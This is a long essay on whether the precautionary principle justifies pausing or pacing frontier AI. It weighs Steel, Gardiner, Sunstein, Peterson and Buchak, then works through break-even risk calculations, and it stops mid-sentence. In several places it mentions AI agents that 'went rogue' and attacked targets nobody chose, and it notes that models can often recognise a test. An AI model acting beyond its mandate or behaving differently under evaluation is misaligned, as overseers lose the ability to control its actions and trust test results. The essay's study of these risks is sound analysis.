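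Steel shows that demanding more evidence before the rule applies cannot repair it by itself, because the harmful effects of the precaution may also meet the higher standard. Steel also objects to a second repair, which is to consider only the danger under discussion. Under that repair, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection would not count the growth of resistant bacteria against the prescription. Steel replies that nobody has given a good reason for ignoring a plausible and serious effect of one's own decision. A government would make the same mistake if it considered only loss of control and never asked who would lead after a pause.

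### Steel's test, applied to a pause and to pacing

Steel's own answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find the right version, a government first decides how much safety it wants and counts any failure to reach that level as the harm. It then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids contradictions. Sometimes no standard does, and the principle then cannot justify the precaution. Steel's example is a preemptive war such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

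The consistency test is simple if evidence is measured by probability. Suppose that training carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that a pause would create a 6% chance of one. A threshold of 5% would rule out both, but a threshold of 10% would rule out only training. Some threshold will separate the two whenever training is the more dangerous option, so the principle defeats itself only if the precaution is at least as dangerous as the activity. Randall, an economist who defends the principle, argues against Sunstein that the dangers of acting and of holding back are seldom equal.

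Nobody has such percentages for AI, so the comparison has to use the kinds of evidence available. A reasonable standard would require a plausible mechanism and behaviour in existing systems that fits the early steps of that mechanism. Loss of control meets this standard, since OpenAI's agents have already attacked targets that nobody chose for them.

Suppose that the United States stopped all frontier training, alone and for years. A Chinese developer using similar methods would face the same danger of losing control. But that danger exists whether or not the Americans stop, and the test should count only what the pause adds. To show that the pause adds to the risk of losing control, a critic needs evidence that the Chinese developer is more careless, or that the Americans would have used their lead to protect everyone. The danger of permanent domination is different, because a long pause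 would change who leads. Autocratic governments already use AI for repression, so this danger arguably meets the standard too. A long pause by one country therefore fails the consistency test if permanent domination counts as the harm, but the result is unclear if only extinction counts.

A verifiable pause that covers every country avoids most of this problem. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a proposal to stop making chips that can train frontier models, while still making chips that can only run approved ones. Advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, which depends on mirrors from one German company. The researchers who proposed the pause think it could last a decade or more. People could keep using existing models against disease, which reduces but does not remove the worry about other catastrophes. The body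 that controlled the chips would hold great power, so the pause would satisfy the precautionary principle, but only if its designers could show that this body could not become the permanent ruler that people fear.

Pacing passes more easily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay of that length uses up only part of the American lead over China. It also sacrifices much less than a global pause, so it is more efficient if it achieves the same safety, but people dispute whether it does. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead. He wants to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with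 China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

Pacing within a lead therefore passes Steel's test, and so does a pause that everyone joins, if demanding conditions are met. The test does not settle which is better, because they differ in how much safety they would provide. Gardiner's restricted version of the principle relies on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It would not settle the matter either, as long as each side can describe a catastrophe that follows from the other's policy.

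### How much evidence is enough: the Trinity test

Physicists faced a question about the knowledge condition before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller had suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts what followed. Hans Bethe estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, and by Compton's later account the two agreed that they needed further experiments to be sure. But by the time of the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

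The main written analysis was a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a region of hot air with how fast that region would lose energy through radiation. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption most favorable to ignition. For example, they treated nitrogen nuclei as fusing about as readily as their size would allow, and assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts of useful energy, the most they thought possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such high temperatures.

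The three men allowed for a remote chance that the air could burn in "some other less simple" way, and wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the true safety margin was wider.

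A calculation like this can fail because of bad luck or an error in the argument. Suppose that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that in those cases the chance of ignition is one in a hundred. Even if the calculation gives a risk of zero, the remaining risk is one in 100,000, or an expected 23,000 deaths among the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Checking the argument is therefore worth a great deal of effort.

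Before the test, the physicists needed more than Bethe's estimate, though not proof that no other kind of burning could occur, which nobody could ever have supplied. They should have had a written calculation that used the worst plausible value wherever data were missing, had it checked by people with no stake in the bomb, and tried to measure the one reaction on which the answer depended. They could also have looked to stars, since some contain hot nitrogen for billions of years and astronomers have never seen it burn abnormally fast. Germany had already surrendered by July 1945, so the fear of a Nazi bomb was no longer a reason to skip these steps.

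AI researchers have far more evidence of danger than the physicists had and far less evidence of safety. According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so these answers do not show that irreversible harm is likely, but they do make the worry much more than a bare possibility. The physicists could also rely on an energy balance that set a limit whatever else happened, and nobody has found a comparable law for what a trained model can do. In both cases, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Larger bombs reduced the estimated margin and so needed a new safety argument, and a more capable model needs one too.

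### Vagueness, and More's opposite rule

Even with an agreed standard of evidence, the principle may be too vague to use. Turner and Hartzell object that the Wingspread wording does not specify who must take the precautions or pay for them, what counts as a threat, or how much caution would be too much. For a frontier model, a "precautionary measure" could mean abstaining from the activity (cancelling the training run), making harm less likely (improving the model's alignment), limiting the damage (keeping the weights private) or repairing it afterwards (preparing to shut down hijacked computers). A company that only prepared for such a shutdown could still call itself precautionary.

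They also find that each attempt to make the principle more precise causes a new problem. If a weak suspicion is enough to require action, people will often have to act before they know which action would help. Requiring measures to be cost-effective prevents excess, but it brings back the economic calculation that the principle was supposed to replace. They suspect the principle is plausible only because it is vague, and such vagueness may suit a political slogan but not a rule for making decisions.

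The statement "Pacing the Frontier" supports the criticism that the precautionary principle is vague enough to attract people who disagree about what it requires. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. People can sign it even if they disagree entirely about when slowing down would become necessary. Still, vagueness is a reason to specify the principle for each use and does not show that it is false. Negligence law also relies on a general idea, reasonable care, that courts and regulators have to make precise for surgeons and lorry drivers.

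The transhumanist philosopher Max More has proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable and even critical to humanity, so he places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He argues that they should assess risks by the available science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and keep restrictions proportionate to the size and probability of the effects.

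More and Steel are closer than their slogans suggest, since both require precautions to be proportionate and count the harm that precautions do. They differ over what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. More's rule then lets the innovator proceed, which is sensible if people can correct mistakes. But when the harm is irreversible, there may be no proof that a restriction was needed until the harm has occurred. An existential catastrophe would also end the freedom to innovate, so someone who values that freedom as highly as More does has reason to make an exception for such risks.

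### Who should have to prove what

The developer knows most about its own model. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) takes up an argument that Judge Weeramantry made about French nuclear tests in 1995, that a party creating a threat should have to show that its activity is safe when it holds most of the information about the threat. The opposite rule, which lets a company proceed until someone else proves danger, also gives the company a reason not to look for any. The law also has to act before an existential catastrophe because nobody could pay for one afterwards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* contrasts AI with a chemical plant, whose owners can pay the victims of an explosion through insurance or a compensation fund.

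These are good reasons to make the developer produce the evidence, but not to let it judge that evidence. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects to companies alone assessing the risks of products they profit from. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, find that secrecy at many AI companies makes safety claims hard to verify, and propose documentation duties modelled partly on those for nuclear energy and aviation software.

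Critics should bear some of the burden of proof too. If any suspicion obliged a company to prove its model safe, a rival could stop the company by inventing one. It would be fairer to require the critic or regulator to describe a credible way the model could cause serious harm, and only then require the developer to answer. The OpenAI incident and the expert survey would easily meet the first requirement for the most capable models, but not for a small model that sorts photographs.

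Whether a developer can meet its part of the burden of proof depends on what it has to prove. Absolute safety is unachievable, and Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Defenders of a reversed burden usually ask for less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent must prove safety up to some threshold, and it is a common misconception that the proof must be certain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and would make developers responsible for them.

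A developer can often make a safety case for a weak model by showing that it lacks the ability to do great harm, much as the physicists argued that the air could not supply enough energy. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to show that safeguards would contain it or that it would not misbehave, and testing alone cannot establish this to a high standard. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million at that confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can often recognise a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for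 much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He proposes that companies adopt rough commitments now, of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that", and revise them as they learn. Early commitments would often be poorly justified, and he asks critics to judge them partly by how often companies improve them. Starting this way is sensible while mistakes are recoverable, but it is less convincing for a model that could cause irreversible harm.

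The developer of such a model should have to explain why the known routes to catastrophe are closed, make the worst plausible assumption where evidence is missing, and let outsiders look for routes it overlooked. Showing that its tests found nothing should not be enough. If no developer can yet meet this requirement, it amounts to a ban on the most capable models and has to pass Steel's test as a ban. If only one country applied it for years, a developer that has to prove nothing could take the lead. Applying it to everyone who can train such a model would prevent that.

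## When it is rational to decide by the worst case

A developer that fills every gap in its evidence with the worst plausible assumption already gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The maximin rule takes this to the extreme by counting only each option's worst outcome. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* when the world is in state *s*, the rule is to choose the option whose lowest *u*(*a*, *s*) is highest. The rule uses no probabilities, so it appeals to people who doubt that anyone can supply them for AI.

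Suppose the world is now worth 185. A more capable AI system would raise that to 200 if it succeeds and reduce it to 0 if it causes a catastrophe. Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, 185 without the system and 0 with it, and rejects the system. They would still reject it if success were worth a million and the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, so maximin is absurd as a general rule for making decisions.

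The rule can still seem sensible in particular cases. In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) imagines a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Anyone who knows nothing else should probably choose the second option. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, many people would choose the first, since they accept about the same risk whenever they drive ten miles.

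### Gardiner's conditions, tested on frontier AI

The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for one special situation, in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Gardiner adapted Rawls's reasoning to environmental policy. His core precautionary principle allows people to decide by the worst case when four conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
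- The choosers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have outcomes that people can hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb that is strongest when all his conditions hold to a high degree. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met those conditions. Sunstein notes in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, that the crops now look like a badly dated example, so anyone who adds AI to the list should be careful.

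Human extinction is an outcome people can hardly accept. Loss of control is also realistic enough to consider, given how OpenAI's agents behaved in 2026.

Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use depends on the decision. In the example, building the system has the higher expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below 7.5%, because 0.925 × 200 = 185. If all informed people put the chance between 1% and 5%, they would not need to agree on a figure. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when uncertainty has known bounds. But estimates of the danger from AI fall on both sides of the break-even point, from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Hinton's 20%. These estimates are not for a single system, but they suggest the disagreement is wide enough to change the decision.

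However, Stefánsson (2018) points out in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that decision-makers can often judge one outcome more likely than another without assigning a probability to either. For example, someone might reasonably think that racing makes loss of control more likely than slow development does. Maximin ignores this comparison, even though it is the main reason for wanting to slow down.

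Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. The 15 points between 185 and 200 would have to include the cures Amodei expects for most major diseases and any growth in incomes. Gardiner argues that the condition holds for climate change because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. One could argue that it also holds for a short slowdown in AI, which would only postpone the gains. But a patient who would die during the delay does care about a cure, and declaring that humanity cares little about that loss doesn't make it small. A permanent ban is much further from meeting the condition because it would also give up all the later gains.

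A defender could relax the condition and ask only that the gains be small compared with the possible loss. That is more plausible, but it requires people to weigh gains against losses, which the original condition was supposed to make unnecessary. Keeping the condition strict, Sunstein objects, leaves the principle with little use, because people should obviously give up trifling gains to avoid a catastrophe. Gardiner's principle therefore gives the most support to short delays that sacrifice little, and much less to the long restrictions that people dispute.

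### Who can guarantee the minimum

The argument also assumes that somebody can secure the 185 by holding back. A single developer cannot do this if capable rivals continue. Its worst case is then 0 whether or not it builds the system, so maximin gives it no reason to prefer restraint. Its decision might still change the probability of a catastrophe, but maximin does not use probabilities.

If everyone who could build such a system held back, it could not cause a catastrophe. That would raise the minimum but not guarantee it, because other catastrophes could happen and somebody might cheat. If the participants could verify that everyone was holding back, they could come close to guaranteeing it.

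For this reason, Gardiner's principle is better suited to a group that can act together than to a lone company. It may support conditional restraint, since a developer that offers to stop if its rivals stop helps create the option with the better worst case. If the rivals refuse, that option does not exist, and the developer must decide on some other basis.

### Whether precaution has a core

Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single decision rule captures precaution. She draws on navigation, where people use different precautionary practices at different stages of dealing with a dilemma. A captain might slow down in fog, post a lookout and prepare the lifeboats. Thalos argues that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong, so it makes little sense for Gardiner to place his principle in the middle of such a scale.

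*Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?* notes that people have proposed both maximin and minimax regret as the precautionary principle, and that these formal rules can conflict. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what the chooser gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. With the figures above, both rules favour holding back. But suppose that disease and poverty make the present world worth only 50. Maximin still favours holding back. Minimax regret now favours building, because holding back could lead to a regret of 150 if the system would have succeeded, while building could lead to a regret of only 50.

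Thalos is right that most precautions against AI risks, such as testing a model or keeping its weights private, do not require maximin. But a developer that has finished its tests still needs some way to decide whether to start an irreversible project. Gardiner's conditions could help with that decision even if they do not explain precaution in general.

### Sunstein on catastrophes without probabilities

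In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle alongside his principle for irreversible harm. The catastrophic harm principle calls for governments to take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and governments may face deep uncertainty. The first two reasons support correcting mistakes in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Only deep uncertainty could justify replacing that analysis with maximin.

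When probabilities cannot be assigned to outcomes, Sunstein calls the situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Many economists deny that it exists, because they think people's choices always reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein replies that he could infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but that would not show that the dogs had any good basis for them. As an example, he asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone could justify an answer.

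He also defends maximin against the complaint that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. That complaint assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities or has to act as if they did. If the chooser has no probabilities to go on, picking the safer option does not show that they would reject every gamble with known odds. But the complaint does apply if they know that the probability of the worst case lies within a narrow band and that every value in the band is tiny.

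Sunstein still doubts that governments should adopt maximin in general, because he thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and the rule can be extremely expensive to follow. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 very bad but lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are 90% likely. In another of his examples, a technology might yield $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, although a government could easily absorb the loss.

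Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Both questions can be answered roughly without probabilities. For AI, the first answer supports precaution, because extinction is far worse than the ordinary failure of a product. The second depends on the policy, since people lose much less from a few months' delay than from a ban. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

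### The dispute over incoherence

Some philosophers object that a precautionary rule for choosing acts cannot be consistent with other reasonable rules. This differs from the objection that precautions can be dangerous too. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems about it. The stronger one starts from four requirements, in which a "fatal" outcome is any outcome bad enough to count as a catastrophe:

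- **Precaution:** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedean condition:** A better chance of a good non-fatal outcome instead of a worse one can exactly balance some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome.
- **Dominance:** Do not prefer an act to another that does at least as well in every possible state of the world.
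- **Total order:** Preferences rank all the acts, and they are transitive, so someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.

No set of preferences can meet all four. Stefánsson later proved a stronger version, which does not need dominance and requires only that the benefits at least balance the added danger. The conflict arises because small increases in danger add up. Suppose that "sufficiently more likely" means at least one percentage point more likely. (The theorem itself needs only comparisons of likelihood, not numbers.) Model *A* has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, model *B* has 2.6% and model *C* has 3.2%. Moving from *A* to *B*, or from *B* to *C*, adds 0.6 points of danger but enough benefit to make up for it. *B* is then at least as good as *A*, and *C* is at least as good as *B*, so by transitivity *C* is at least as good as *A*. But *C* is 1.2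 points more dangerous than *A*, so by the precautionary requirement *A* is better than *C*.

Developers could make this mistake with real models by comparing each new one only with the previous one. A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would avoid the contradiction, but Stefánsson shows that it creates a different problem. If ten projects each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, each is well below a 3% ceiling, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 4.9%. A regulator that licensed them one at a time would approve them all and exceed its own limit. To stay within the limit, it would have to consider all the projects together, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

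*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) rejects Peterson's argument for three reasons. One is that its theorem assumes a list of all possible outcomes, but many people want precaution most when nobody can list them. Another is that the Archimedean condition contradicts the idea behind the principle. Someone who thinks no ordinary benefit can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe will reject that condition, so the theorem does not show that their views are inconsistent.

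His remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that one method kills the repair team in a single situation with a probability of 10%, while the other kills them in any of four situations, each with a probability of 5%. Peterson's requirement favours the second method because 5% is lower than 10%, even though that method is twice as likely to kill the team. Stefánsson replies that situations with the same results should count as one. He grants that the problem remains when the fatal outcomes differ, so he limits the requirement to acts with only one possible fatal outcome, which is still enough to produce the contradiction.

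Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that defenders of the precautionary principle cannot avoid contradiction simply by saying that some likelihoods or values are incomparable. He allows some likelihoods to be incomparable, and assumes that people can say which options are acceptable when they have to choose, but not that they can rank every pair. In place of the Archimedean condition, he assumes that at least one pair of options has the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely, and that one option in the pair is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to lead to the catastrophe. The precautionary requirement makes that option unacceptable, so it contradicts this assumption even without transitivity or dominance. As for unknown outcomes, Stewart allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but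 doubts that the principle can be useful without one.

The proof is short because Stewart's assumption nearly contradicts the precautionary requirement. Boyer-Kassem is therefore right that someone who never accepts such a trade-off is consistent, but few people are so strict. Stefánsson observes that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. Anyone who agrees with them must at some point put such benefits ahead of precaution. The theorems rule out combining an inflexible version of the principle with ordinary trade-offs, but they don't show that the principle as a whole is incoherent.

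According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would keep the precautionary principle as a guide to what people should believe. Stewart suggests a way to keep it as a guide to action, by considering trade-offs first and the worst case second. The decision-maker lists the sets of probabilities that the evidence permits and keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one set. Of these options, the decision-maker picks the one whose lowest expected value across those sets is highest.

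In the AI example, suppose the evidence permits any chance of catastrophe from 0.38% to 20%. Building then has an expected value between 160 and about 199, and holding back is worth 185. Each option is best under some of the permitted probabilities, so both pass the first step. At the second step, the chooser holds back, because 185 is more than 160, the worst expected value of building. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, building would be worth at least 190, and the first step would rule out holding back. This two-step rule is a more reasonable use of the worst case than maximin, because it considers the worst case only when the evidence doesn't settle the trade-off. But the decision depends heavily on who may add an estimate to the permitted range.

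### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. They are ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding pessimistically when nobody can give precise probabilities, and risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are precise. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters.

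If experts in the example learned that the chance of success was exactly 95%, ambiguity would no longer be a reason to reject the system. Most people who fear extinction would find this strange, since a 5% chance of losing everything is just as serious when it is known exactly. Risk-avoidance explains why they could still object.

The theory behind this claim appears in Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. The usual calculation multiplies the improvement from the worst outcome to a better one by the probability *p* of getting it. In Buchak's theory, people multiply it by *r*(*p*) instead, where *r* describes their attitude to risk. With two possible outcomes, an option is worth

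worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worst outcome).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², good outcomes count for less unless they are certain. With a 95% chance of success, the AI system has an expected value of 0.95 × 200 = 190, which is more than 185, so expected value favours the gamble. Squaring the probability gives 0.9025 × 200 = 180.5, which is less than 185, so a person with this attitude should reject it.

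| Chance of success | Expected value | Value using *p*² | Value using *p*^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 162 | 153.7 |
| 95% | 190 | 180.5 | 175.9 |
| 97% | 194 | 188.2 | 185.3 |
| 99% | 198 | 196 | 195 |

Someone who maximizes expected value accepts up to a 7.5% chance of catastrophe. The limit falls to about 3.8% with the risk function *p*² and 3.1% with *p*^2.5, while someone who follows maximin accepts no chance at all. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the hope of doing better. She estimates, very tentatively, that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which is roughly what *p*^2.5 implies.

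The result also depends on how good success would be. If success were worth more than about 205 rather than 200, someone using *p*² would accept the gamble at a 95% chance of success. If it were worth 400, they would accept up to a 32% chance of catastrophe. So risk-avoidance cannot settle the question for people who disagree about how much AI would improve the world. The example assumes that the present is already worth over nine-tenths of what success would bring, which many who expect AI to end most disease would reject.

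Risk-avoidance is more useful than maximin when no policy is completely safe. In one of Buchak's climate examples, unrestricted industry has a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions lowers the chance of the same disaster to 1%, but the good outcome is worth 0. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because they share a worst case. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, at −25 against −100. With the risk function *p*^2.5, the values are about −764 for unrestricted industry and −248 for the limits, so a cautious person chooses the limits. The same reasoning applies to slowing AI development if doing so lowers the danger without removing it. A developer acting alone could also use this calculation, provided its restraint lowers the overall chance of catastrophe.

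Attitudes to risk usually matter less when a gamble is repeated. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. Over a long series of tosses, almost everyone should take the coin, because their average winnings will be close to $5 a toss. The risks from successive AI systems do not average out in this way, because one existential catastrophe ends the series. If ten independent systems each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

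### Choosing a risk for everyone

Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept in their own lives. Someone may give up a safe career in law for a small chance of success in music, while a more cautious person may stay in law. But a developer that builds a dangerous system risks everyone's life. Its leaders may be willing to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe, but this does not show that anyone else is.

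Under Buchak's proposed Risk Principle, anyone who decides for another person should assume that this person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know otherwise. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them. The driver does not need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to skip the repair.

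Buchak admits that she cannot explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution, and relies on ordinary practice instead. The seatbelt case may be persuasive only because the passengers lose so little by waiting. If they were on their way to hospital, the driver could not assume that they wanted to wait for the repair. Some patients who hope for cures from AI are in that position, and may reasonably prefer the gamble. Other people, including healthy adults and parents of young children, may just as reasonably reject it, so no single attitude to risk fits everyone.

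*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) examines a related step in Buchak's work, from how one person weighs the possible outcomes of their own life to how a society should rank the positions of different people. The step is questionable because a person who takes a risk and loses also had a chance of gaining, while in a society the people who gain from a policy may not be the ones who lose. An existential catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, so AI looks more like a shared gamble in that respect, but the benefits of going ahead would still be unequal. An investor in an AI company and a farmer with no access to its products would face the same danger, but the investor would stand to gain far more.

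For climate policy, Buchak counts the preferences of both people now alive and future people, whom we must presume to be very cautious, rather than letting the most cautious person decide for everyone. She concludes that the policy should be no riskier than it would be if the two groups' preferences had equal weight. She allows a small group to choose for a larger one if it has the larger group's authorisation or is representative in the relevant way. The leaders of an AI company meet neither condition. An elected government has some authority to take risks for its own citizens, whose attitudes it can try to find out, but none for foreigners or later generations. If it had to presume that foreigners and later generations were as cautious as Buchak thinks it reasonable to be, it could accept the AI system on their behalf only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 3%.

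## What cost-benefit analysis says about slowing AI

A limit of about 3% follows from giving bad outcomes extra weight. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives them no extra weight, but it can recommend restraint even to someone with no aversion to risk. It often favors building AI now over never building it, but developers can also build it a little later. A short delay gives up a small part of what AI could bring, while extinction would destroy all of it.

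### The break-even risk

Let extinction be worth 0, the future without advanced AI *V*₀, and the future with it *V*₁ if all goes well. If building it carries a risk *r* of extinction, going ahead is worth (1 − *r*)*V*₁. That is more than *V*₀ only if

*r* < 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁

With *V*₀ = 100 and *V*₁ = 150, the limit is one third. With the earlier values of 185 and 200, it is 7.5%. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two values, so we can calculate it without putting a price on humanity's future. Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to accept it, because they expect different benefits from AI. Someone who expects AI to make the future 10% better should accept a risk of up to 9%, and someone who expects it to make the future twice as good should accept up to 50%.

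The rule is too permissive as a test for building now because it ignores the option to wait. At a 10% risk, building now is worth 135 in the first example, well above 100. But if two years of safety work would halve the risk, building two years later could be worth about 141.

### What a delay has to achieve

Calculating that figure requires a discount rate *d*, the yearly rate at which people count later benefits for less. A benefit *T* years away then counts for e^(−*dT*) of its full value. Suppose that waiting *T* years lowers the risk from *p* to *q*, and ignore everything people enjoy in the meantime. Waiting is better if e^(−*dT*)(1 − *q*)*V*₁ is more than (1 − *p*)*V*₁, which means

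*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)e^(*dT*)

If the initial risk is 10% and the discount rate is 2%, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if the risk remaining afterward, *q*, is below about 6.3%. Safety work would have to remove more than a third of the risk in those two years.

That is too demanding, because people go on living while they wait. If the future without advanced AI brings steady benefits, the years of waiting are worth *V*₀(1 − e^(−*dT*)), and the condition becomes

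*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)e^(*dT*) + (*V*₀/*V*₁)(e^(*dT*) − 1)

With *V*₀ = 100 and *V*₁ = 150, the risk has to fall only to about 9.0%, a cut of just under one percentage point instead of 3.7. The table shows how far a two-year delay must lower a 10% risk at other discount rates.

| Discount rate | Ignoring interim benefits | Counting interim benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| 2% | Below 6.3% | Below 9.0% |
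| 5% | Below 0.5% | Below 7.5% |
| 7% | No reduction is enough | Below 6.5% |

The formulas also limit how long a delay can be worthwhile. At a 2% discount rate, eliminating the 10% risk would justify a delay of at most about five years if interim benefits are ignored, or 18 years if they count. But if the risk is above the break-even level of one third, waiting is better even when safety work achieves nothing, because the present world is worth more than the gamble.

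### How much risk extra wealth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) replaces the invented values of *V*₀ and *V*₁ with an economic model. In its simplest form, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so using the AI for another year is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the cost rises to 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once.

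As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists denote by γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would consume 55 times as much and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

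A second version treats extinction as a single risk taken when society adopts the AI. Its rule is the break-even formula, with well-being over time in place of *V*₀ and *V*₁. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

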